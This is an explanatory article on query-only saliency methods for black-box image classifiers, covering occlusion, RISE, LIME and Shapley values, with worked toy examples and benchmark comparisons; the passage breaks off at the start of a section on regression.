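# Real-time saliency for black-box classifiers: explaining a model through query access alone

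## What can queries alone reveal about a classifier?

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "tabby cat". Most classifiers turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the top label. Neither the label nor the probabilities show which part of the image produced them. A saliency map estimates this by giving each part of the image a number for how much it mattered to one output. Many methods for computing such a map read the network's internal state. Query-only methods instead send altered copies of the image to the classifier and build the map from its outputs, so they also work on another company's classifier accessed through a web interface.

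High accuracy does not show what a classifier relied on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class with snow in the picture. A classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give a real example from ResNet50, a widely used network, which predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. Their saliency map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and the classifier had recognised only the white ones as sheep.

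An image region can matter to a classifier in more than one way. Dabkowski and Gal distinguish the smallest region that on its own allows a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of seals, the first region is little more than part of one face with whiskers, yet the classifier is still over 90% confident. The second is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals.

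### Why gradients are the cheap route

The gradient tells how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input value. Neural networks already compute gradients in training, by a backward sweep called back-propagation, and one sweep covers every pixel at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a saliency map. Near a given image, they approximate the score of class $c$ by a linear function,

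$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b,$$

where $w$ is the gradient of the score at that image. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of $w$ across its colour channels. The whole map takes a single backward pass.

Someone with queries alone could approximate the same map by slightly changing one input value at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so this would take 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) criticise attacks that estimate gradients from queries for the same inefficiency, since access to the model's internals provides gradients directly. The gradient may not be worth approximating anyway, because it describes the effect of tiny changes, and a user who asks whether the fish's head mattered usually wants to know what happens without the head.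 Query-only explainers therefore tend to hide whole regions of the image.

### Levels of access

| Level of access | What the explainer receives | Methods that need this level |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Weights, internal activations and gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Gradients only | The output, and its gradient at any chosen input | Gradient saliency, mask optimisation |
| Class probabilities | One number per class | Occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP |
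| Top label only | The name of the winning class | ReX |

Grad-CAM weights a network's internal feature maps by their average gradients, so it needs both activations and gradients. Mask optimisation uses gradients to find a small region whose removal lowers the class probability. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the classifier's output scores. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, RISE averages the scores from many random masks, and LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model to the scores. ReX (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, 2024) looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the label unchanged.

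The phrase "black box" does not match these rows exactly. Dabkowski and Gal use it for any classifier that their method leaves unmodified, yet they train their masking model by sending gradients through that classifier. This training requires more than query access, although the finished masking model needs no access to the classifier at all. People who audit AI systems define the term differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts log-probabilities under "grey-box" access, one step above plain queries. An image classifier normally outputs probabilities, so much of this disagreement is about terminology. But it matters in practice when a provider returns only the top label, because RISE then gets a yes or a no per query instead of a graded answer.

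Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether extra queries can make up for missing access in audit tasks, increasing access from the bare prediction to the raw score and then to the hidden layers. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own network mattered more than access. When the task was to detect a developer who passes off the response to a different input as the real one, access was decisive. Neither task is saliency, so the results don't show how many extra queries would make up for missing access when producing saliency maps. The second task does bear on query-only explainers, since they all assume that the answers really come from the classifier in question.

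### Three choices behind every map

With queries alone, an explainer can only change the input and watch the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, show that 26 existing methods do this by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove those parts, which output they watch, and how they summarise the results. Some of the 26 use gradients to search for a mask. ReX is not among them but also fits this description. The pixel-by-pixel nudging above is the only query-only approach that does not fit, because it changes parts of the input without removing any.

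Removal is harder than it sounds, because a classifier expects a complete image. The usual device is a mask $M$ that has the value 1 where the image stays and 0 where it goes, together with a baseline $A$ that fills the gaps:

$$E = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M).$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $E$ is the edited one, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The baseline may be black, grey, noise, a blurred copy of the image or a patch generated by a model. None of these is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch can pass for grass, which may raise the probability of "giraffe". Blur avoids this, but it barely removes large smooth features such as mountains or a seashore. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX, notes that virtually every masked image the tool produces lies outside the classifier's normal range of data. So a drop in probability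 may mean that the hidden part mattered, or that the edited image was unlike the classifier's normal data.

The size of the parts is also a choice. If every pixel of a 224-by-224 image could be kept or removed independently, there would be $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks. Grouping neighbouring pixels into 50 superpixels, each kept or removed as a whole, reduces this to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Grouping also guards against masks with fine pixel-level detail, which can ruin a prediction through changes that a person would hardly notice. However, the map cannot be finer than its superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues blame LIME's superpixels for its poorer maps, though they were promoting a rival method.

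Most methods track the probability of one class, while some track the log-odds or the classifier's error against the true label. This choice can change the saliency map. A class probability can rise because the scores of other classes fell, so Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images to maximise a class. An explainer that receives only probabilities cannot always distinguish this from a rise in the class's own score.

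The summary usually turns the classifier's outputs into one score per part. Occlusion scores a part by how much the output drops when that part is removed. RISE averages the outputs over all masks that keep the part. LIME fits a weighted sum to the outputs. ReX instead returns a small set of parts that is sufficient for the classification. These methods can disagree sharply even when they use the same outputs.

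### A toy image with three regions

Suppose an image of a goldfish has three regions: A holds the head, B the tail and C the bowl. Each region can be shown or hidden, which gives eight combinations, few enough for an explainer to try them all.

| Regions shown | Probability of "goldfish" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| A | 0.45 |
| B | 0.05 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.15 |
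| A, B and C | 0.95 |

Hiding A from the full image lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.15, a drop of 0.80. Hiding B instead lowers it by 0.40, and hiding C lowers it by 0.10. These drops sum to 1.30, but the probability for the whole image is only 0.90 higher than when nothing is visible.

The surplus of 0.40 comes from the interaction between the head and the tail. The head alone adds 0.40 and the tail alone adds nothing, but together they add 0.80, so half of that gain requires both to be visible. Hiding either one removes this joint gain, so single removal counts the same 0.40 toward both regions. The bowl adds 0.10 whatever else is visible, so single removal measures its contribution correctly.

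Starting from the empty image and showing one region at a time does not help. A scores 0.40, B scores 0 and C scores 0.10, for a total of 0.50, so no region gets credit for the joint gain. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of their framework, that this happens because each score uses a single comparison and neglects interactions. Among the averaging schemes they compare, only Shapley values, which average a region's contribution over all orders of adding the regions, always sum to the full 0.90.

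An explainer that receives only the top label gets much less information from the same eight images. If "goldfish" wins whenever its probability exceeds one half, the head and tail together keep the label, as do the head and bowl, but no single region does. Under ReX's scoring rule, as *You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes it, a part that belongs to a smallest sufficient set of $n$ parts has a responsibility of $1/n$. Head, tail and bowl therefore all score one half. These scores don't reflect the difference between 0.85 and 0.55, which showed that the tail supports the head far better than the bowl does.

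The full table is small for three regions, but it needs $2^d$ answers for $d$ parts, whereas removing one part at a time needs only $d + 1$, including the answer for the original image. Methods that account for interactions in a large image therefore have to sample the table.

### Estimation error and faithfulness

Sampling introduces estimation error, the gap between the computed map and the map that unlimited queries would give, and more queries shrink it. Petsiuk and colleagues, for instance, define a pixel's importance as an average over all possible masks and estimate it from a random selection of them.

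A map is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier relies on, and a map without any estimation error can still be unfaithful. All eight answers for the goldfish are known exactly, yet single removal gives the tail 0.40 and single inclusion gives it 0. More queries would not reconcile these scores, because each is a correct calculation of a different quantity. Similarly, a million queries with a green baseline would show very precisely how the classifier responds to green patches, but the resulting map could still be unfaithful.

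Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, since several popular methods draw random samples. The goldfish example suggests that much of it would remain even with unlimited queries.

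### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing maps without asking people where the object is. Both use the classifier to test a map's ranking of pixels. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, with the highest-ranked pixels removed first. A lower score is better, because a good ranking should make the probability drop sharply early on. For the insertion score, one starts from an image without the evidence and adds pixels in the same order, and a higher area is better.

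Both scores also need a baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts from a black image instead, so its insertion scores are not directly comparable with those in *RISE*.

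The two scores can also rank maps differently. If the three goldfish regions are equal in size, the baseline is the same throughout and straight lines join the points, the ranking A, B, C has a deletion score of 0.27 and an insertion score of 0.60. The ranking A, C, B scores 0.23 and 0.50, which is better on deletion and worse on insertion. Once the head has been deleted, the tail (B) contributes nothing, so deleting the bowl (C) next lowers the classifier's output more. Once the head has been inserted, though, adding the tail raises the output more than adding the bowl.

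### Three kinds of cost

Papers on fast saliency often quote a single speed, which can mislead because a method may need queries both to explain each image and to train an explainer beforehand. Dabkowski and Gal report that optimising a mask for one image normally takes more than 100 iterations, whereas their trained model needs one forward pass and handles over 100 images a second. However, they trained it on 250,000 images. The training objective can require two classifier evaluations per image, so one pass through that set takes up to 500,000 evaluations, roughly as many as 5,000 separate optimisations of 100 steps. Training an explainer is therefore not worthwhile for someone with only a dozen images to explain.

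Waiting time is the third consideration, and it depends partly on whether queries can be sent together. RISE can generate all its masks in advance and send the masked images together, but ReX needs some of the classifier's outputs to determine which regions to divide further. If a query takes 50 milliseconds, 1,000 queries take 50 seconds one after another, but only one second in batches of 50 on hardware that processes a batch as fast as a single image. A provider that charges per query would charge the same amount either way.

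## How do randomly masked images yield a saliency map?

The simplest way to build a saliency map from queries is to cover one part of the image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map in which low values mark the parts of the image that mattered to the classification.

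Zeiler and Fergus show three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone with full access to the network who looked only at that feature would have picked the wrong part of the car. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, though three photographs are weak support for a general claim.

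### What the sliding square costs and misses

If the square has side $w$ and moves in steps of $s$ pixels across an image of side $n$, the number of positions is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{n-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2.$$

A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all. Measuring the drop takes one more query, for the original image. A 4-pixel step gives 1,681 positions, and a 1-pixel step gives 25,921. The procedure uses no random sampling, so two runs give the same map.

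The user has to choose the size of the square in advance. A small square may leave enough of a large object visible for the classifier to recognise it, while a large square covers a small object together with its surroundings. The user also chooses the baseline. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

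Testing more positions does not help when either of two regions is enough for the classifier. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.90 if at least one fish is visible and 0.05 if neither is. Covering one fish changes nothing, so both fish get a score of zero unless the square is large enough to cover them together. The toy image had the opposite error, because removing one region at a time counted the joint gain of head and tail twice. Both errors arise because the explainer tests each region only with everything else visible.

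### Importance as an average over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides a random selection of regions in each query. If each of the two fish has an even chance of staying visible, a quarter of the masks hide both. The average output is 0.90 over the masks that keep a given fish and about 0.69 over all masks. Both fish therefore stand out, although covering either one alone had no effect.

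Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected output given that the mask keeps this pixel:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right].$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the class in question, $X$ is the image and $M$ is a random mask. The baseline is zero, so a removed pixel simply goes dark. To compute the expectation, one writes it as a sum over all possible masks $m$ and applies the definition of conditional probability:

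$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(X \odot m)\, P[M = m,\; M(\lambda)=1].$$

The joint probability on the right equals $P[M=m]$ if the mask $m$ keeps the pixel, and zero if it does not. Since $m(\lambda)$ is itself 1 or 0 in these two cases, the joint probability is $m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]$. For the same reason, the probability that a mask keeps the pixel is the mask's average value there, $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$. This gives

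$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_m f(X \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m].$$

Read for all pixels at once, the formula makes the saliency map a weighted sum of masks, in which each mask's weight depends on the class probability it produced. RISE estimates this sum from $N$ random masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

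In practice, the explainer multiplies each mask by the probability that the classifier returned for the masked image, adds up the results and divides by a constant. This takes one query per mask. If the classifier returns probabilities for every class, the same queries can produce a map for each class, so making both the "sheep" and "cow" maps of one photograph takes no more queries than making either one.

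RISE can also explain outputs $f$ other than class probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning model, with $f$ as the probability of the next word given the image and the sentence so far. For a street photograph they obtained separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage".

### From a small grid to a full-size mask

The derivation holds for any distribution of masks, but the choice strongly affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid switching each pixel on or off independently, for the same reasons other methods use superpixels.

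RISE builds each mask from a 7 by 7 grid, setting each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. RISE enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, and then crops it to 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset. Even this small grid has $2^{49}$ possible patterns, about 560 trillion, so RISE can only sample them.

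The interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked image, which a classifier might treat as part of an object. The random offset moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask, so the map does not show a fixed grid of squares the way LIME's maps show their superpixels. But a mask usually keeps or dims nearby pixels together, so RISE cannot cleanly separate two details that are much closer together than the width of a cell.

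Interpolation also gives the masks values between 0 and 1, so many pixels are dimmed rather than kept or removed. The sampling formula counts a pixel at half brightness as half kept. The pixel's saliency is still a weighted average of the classifier's outputs, but it no longer exactly matches its definition as the expected output given that the pixel is visible.

### RISE on the toy image

The goldfish example has only three regions, so we can calculate its RISE scores exactly. If each region is kept with probability 1/2, all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions are equally likely, and a region's score is the average of the model's outputs for the four combinations in which it is visible.

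| Region | Outputs in the average | RISE score |
|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.45, 0.85, 0.55, 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B (tail) | 0.05, 0.85, 0.15, 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C (bowl) | 0.15, 0.55, 0.15, 0.95 | 0.45 |
| An irrelevant region | All eight | 0.40 |

An irrelevant region would score 0.40, not zero. Keeping it doesn't affect which other regions are kept, so its score is the average output over all masks. A RISE score therefore means little without comparison to the rest of the map. The head's 0.70 is 0.30 above the irrelevant level, while the bowl's 0.45 is only 0.05 above it.

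With a keep probability of 1/2, this excess is half the average difference between keeping a region and hiding it. Doubling it gives 0.60 for the head, 0.20 for the tail and 0.10 for the bowl, so RISE splits the joint gain of 0.40 equally between head and tail. The three values add up to the full 0.90 because the only interaction in the toy image is between two regions. They need not add up when three or more regions interact.

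### How many masks it takes to rank two regions

Suppose an explainer sampled the eight combinations at random, as RISE does with its masks. How reliably would it rank the tail above the bowl? The true gap between their scores is 0.05. Because RISE divides by the keep probability of 1/2, each mask adds twice its output to the total of every region it keeps. Masks that keep both regions, or neither, leave the gap unchanged. The other four contribute as follows:

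| Regions shown | Contribution to the gap between B and C |
|---|---|
| B | +0.10 |
| A and B | +1.70 |
| C | −0.30 |
| A and C | −1.10 |

These contributions average to the correct 0.05 over all eight combinations, but their standard deviation is about 0.72. With $N$ masks, the standard error of the estimated gap is that standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$. With 100 masks it is about 0.072, which is larger than the gap, and the explainer would rank the bowl above the tail roughly one time in four. About 840 masks would make the gap twice its standard error. With 8,000 masks the standard error falls to 0.008, and a wrong ranking becomes very unlikely.

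Some of this noise is avoidable. By chance, a sample of 100 masks may keep the tail 55 times and the bowl 46 times, which raises the tail's score relative to the bowl's whatever the classifier returns. Dividing each region's total by the number of masks that kept it, instead of the expected number, lowers the standard error for 100 masks to about 0.046.

The same arithmetic helps explain a weakness that Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge. In failure cases shown in their appendix, the map marks the important features but also shows noise across the background. They attribute this partly to sampling and say it occurs especially with objects of varying sizes. In the toy image, an irrelevant region's score has a standard error of 0.062 with 100 masks, so it could easily exceed the bowl's score, even though the bowl's true score is 0.05 higher. With 8,000 masks, the standard error falls to about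 0.007.

RISE typically needs thousands of masks to converge, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical slides. The review recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks.

### The ImageNet test

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and the sliding square on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used two classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16, and computed the deletion and insertion scores of each method's maps.

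| Method | Work per image | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 masks (4,000 for VGG16) | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 1,000 samples | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | About 441 positions | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

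RISE had the best result in every column, even though Grad-CAM had access to the network's internals. Most of its leads are much larger than the variation between runs. On ResNet50, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.0005 for deletion and 0.0006 for insertion. The exception is deletion on VGG16, where RISE led LIME by 0.0034 with a standard deviation of 0.0025. These deviations are for averages over a whole dataset, so they do not measure how stable a single image's map is.

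On ResNet50, RISE used eight times as many queries as LIME and about 18 times as many as the sliding square. LIME used the default number in its code, and Petsiuk and colleagues did not report how it performs with 8,000 samples. The table therefore supports the claim that RISE with a large budget gives better maps than LIME with its usual one, but it does not establish which method makes better use of each query. A larger budget would have helped the sliding square less, because extra positions would not have revealed how regions interact.

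Petsiuk and colleagues say that RISE requires a lot of computation and suggest that choosing masks more cleverly could reduce it. Later methods took up this idea.

### Pointing at the object

They also ran the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside the box a person has drawn around the object. They compared methods on two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO, and RISE was the only method that relied on queries alone. On VGG16, RISE came first on both, with 87.3% on VOC against 80.0% for the runner-up and 50.7% on MSCOCO against 49.6%.

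On ResNet50, RISE came third, scoring 88.9% on VOC and 55.6% on MSCOCO. Class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that works only on certain network designs, scored 90.6% and 58.4%. The c-MWP method, which traces the class score back through the network's neurons, also scored slightly higher than RISE on both datasets.

A poor result in the pointing game is weak evidence against a map. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would count as a miss. The game measures agreement with a person's idea of where the object is, so it tests faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object.

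### Comparisons since 2025

RISE remains a standard baseline, but newer methods now clearly beat it on insertion and deletion, the scores its inventors proposed. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, tested it on images that a ResNet-101 classified correctly. RISE scored 0.622 on insertion and 0.248 on deletion, well ahead of plain gradient saliency at 0.466 and 0.375. A greedy search, which builds up the image by repeatedly adding the most useful region, reached 0.841 and 0.130.

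The search needed about 4,080 queries per image, roughly half the budget of RISE in the 2018 ResNet50 test, so a lack of queries is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the search selects regions by almost the same quantity that the insertion score measures, which gives it a built-in advantage. RISE estimates a pixel's average usefulness over many random contexts, and the pixels with the highest averages don't necessarily form the best small set.

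RISE still does well in some settings against explainers that use a network's internals. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested four model families on images of semiconductor wafers. For each family, RISE beat the explainer matched to it on the deletion metric.

The broadest recent comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods on 1,000 images and eight networks, with mixed results. Most of the networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. RISE had the best average rank for stability (its maps changed little when the input changed slightly), and LIME ranked significantly worse.

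RISE's maps were also the most diffuse, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a sparseness scale where higher values mean more concentrated maps. LIME scored between 0.76 and 0.90. The two findings may be connected, since a nearly flat map has little that can change. Nishankar and colleagues make a similar point about attention rollout, a transformer method whose maps are very stable but almost flat.

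In a pointing game on ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.82, tied for last with plain gradient saliency among the eleven methods that run on that network. Occlusion scored 0.95, LIME 0.94 and Grad-CAM 0.98. A randomly chosen point scores about 0.61 because the objects are large and usually central. RISE outscored Grad-CAM on two transformers with a simplified form of attention, by 0.92 to 0.70 on one and 0.78 to 0.55 on the other. Unlike RISE, which only queries the model, Grad-CAM depends on how a network arranges its internal features.

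The benchmark did not show which maps are most faithful. One of its two faithfulness measures did not distinguish the methods at all. On the other, RISE had the highest value on three of the eight networks, but the overall differences between methods were not quite statistically significant.

RISE took 0.67 seconds per image on average, compared with 1.49 for LIME, 11.0 for occlusion and 0.03 for Grad-CAM. Occlusion was the slowest here, although it needed only a fraction of RISE's queries in the 2018 test. Running times depend as much on the step size, the number of masks and the batching as on the method.

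## How do LIME and KernelSHAP turn answers into feature weights?

In RISE, a region's score is noisy because it also depends on which other regions the masks happened to keep. LIME and KernelSHAP send the classifier the same kind of masked images but fit a single equation to all the answers. The equation predicts each answer by adding up the weights of the visible regions. Because the weights are fitted together, each one can account for the other regions that were visible.

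### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for classifiers of any kind, including those that label text. A network may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but they reasoned that a simple model could still match it for inputs close to one particular image. For images, this local surrogate is a weighted sum,

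$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is not. The weight $\beta_j$ is the superpixel's score. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the standard software finds the weights:

1. LIME divides the image into superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
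2. It creates 1,000 masks by flipping a fair coin for each superpixel, and fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's average colour.
3. It queries the classifier with the masked images and gives more weight to answers for images close to the original.
4. It fits the local surrogate to the weighted answers and highlights the superpixels with the largest positive scores, usually five.

The fit minimises

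$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \beta_j^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{r_i})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's answer to masked image $i$, and $r_i$ is the share of superpixels that remain visible. The kernel width $\nu$ controls how quickly an answer loses weight as more superpixels are hidden. At the default of 0.25, an image with half its superpixels hidden counts about half as much as the original. The term with $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, which pulls the scores slightly toward zero. Garreau and Mardaoui treat it as negligible for 1,000 queries and about 100 superpixels.

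The 2016 paper uses a sparse fit instead. A procedure called Lasso picks $K$ superpixels, and least squares then sets the weights for those alone, so the user sees a short list. Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$ to explain why Google's Inception network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds have. Explaining each Inception prediction took around ten minutes.

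They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's maps. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. A map can help people notice a shortcut, though few real shortcuts are this obvious.

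### What each setting changes

LIME's map depends on where the superpixel boundaries fall. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that LIME marked fewer irrelevant areas with the alternatives than with quickshift. Small, evenly sized superpixels worked best on malaria images but might do worse where the relevant features are large and uneven. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), image noise can also change the superpixels and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant.

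The fill matters because a superpixel can only get a high score if hiding it changes the image. Filling a patch of smooth snow with its own average colour, the software's default, changes almost nothing, so the patch's score could be near zero even if the classifier depends on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out hidden superpixels instead. With the default fill, their students might have seen much less evidence that the classifier relied on snow.

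The toy image of the goldfish shows the effect of the kernel width. If the explainer queries all eight combinations of head, tail and bowl and omits the ridge penalty, the scores are:

| Kernel width | Head (A) | Tail (B) | Bowl (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.12 |
| Very wide | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the full image and the three images with one region hidden count, so the fit reproduces the drops in output from hiding each region alone. With a very wide kernel, all eight answers count equally. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a superpixel's weight is then twice the difference between the average output over masks that keep it and the average over all masks. This is twice the amount by which its RISE score exceeds an irrelevant region's, so LIME and RISE estimate essentially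 the same quantity at this extreme.

*Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about which width is right, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the width is especially hard to set with many features.

With many superpixels, even a narrow kernel cannot make the explanation local, because LIME hardly ever samples an image close to the original. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each of 50 superpixels, only about one mask in 84,000 keeps 40 or more. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, using a photograph of a hyena that a network classified with 99.46% probability. As they increased the number of superpixels from 50 to 200, the network's answers to the masked images became more similar and LIME's map became flatter.

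The 2016 paper describes a different sampling scheme, which first draws the number of superpixels to keep and would therefore include some nearly complete images. Rashid and colleagues propose a similar scheme that draws a new keep probability for every mask, then reweights the answers to correct for the changed proportions. On 150 ImageNet photographs, their scheme produced a wider range of answers and maps with more contrast. The added contrast is not evidence that the maps are more faithful, because the reweighting restores the coin-flip proportions, so with unlimited queries their scheme and coin-flip sampling should produce the same map.

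Since the masks are random, two runs on the same image can also give different maps. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge as the number of queries grows. However, their bound on the number of queries needed contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which exceeds $10^{27}$ at the default width $\nu$, so it gives no guidance for a realistic budget. Dozens of LIME variants try to fix this and other problems. It is hard to say which works best, because Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME Should I Trust?*, found that about half the publications provided no code and that many compared their variant only with the original LIME.

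Someone with access to gradients can get a roughly similar map with much less work. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged the gradients at 20 points between the original image and the filled one, then summed the results within each superpixel. For the Inception network, they compared the top five superpixels from this method with the top five from LIME, which needed 1,000 queries. Of all the superpixels listed, about 35% appeared on both lists, compared with 5% for a random choice.

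### Credit averaged over orders of arrival

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's kernel by judgement. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members, and it starts from requirements that a fair division should meet. For an image, the members are regions, and the earnings $v(S)$ are the classifier's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

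$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ regions. The bracket is the amount that region $i$ adds when the regions in $S$ are already visible. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those regions arrive before $i$.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies four axioms, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, present as follows:

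- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole gain, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount in every context get the same score.
- Null player: a region that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if an output is the sum of two others, each region's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The goldfish image has three regions and therefore six orders of arrival:

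| Order | Head adds | Tail adds | Bowl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each row adds up to 0.90, so the averages do too. The joint gain of 0.40 goes to whichever of the head and tail comes second, and since each comes second in half of the orders, the gain is split equally between them. In the photograph of two goldfish, covering one fish at a time gave both a score of zero, but their Shapley values are 0.425 each.

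These scores for the toy image match LIME's scores with a very wide kernel, but the two methods can differ when more than two regions interact. With such a kernel, LIME satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity, but not efficiency. Garreau and Mardaoui analyze a detector that outputs 1 if a complete shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, LIME gives each of them about $1/2^{p-1}$, even one that contains only a sliver of the shape. With four superpixels, each gets about 0.125, for a total of about 0.5, while the Shapley values are 0.25 each and add up to the full output of 1.

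### The same values from a regression

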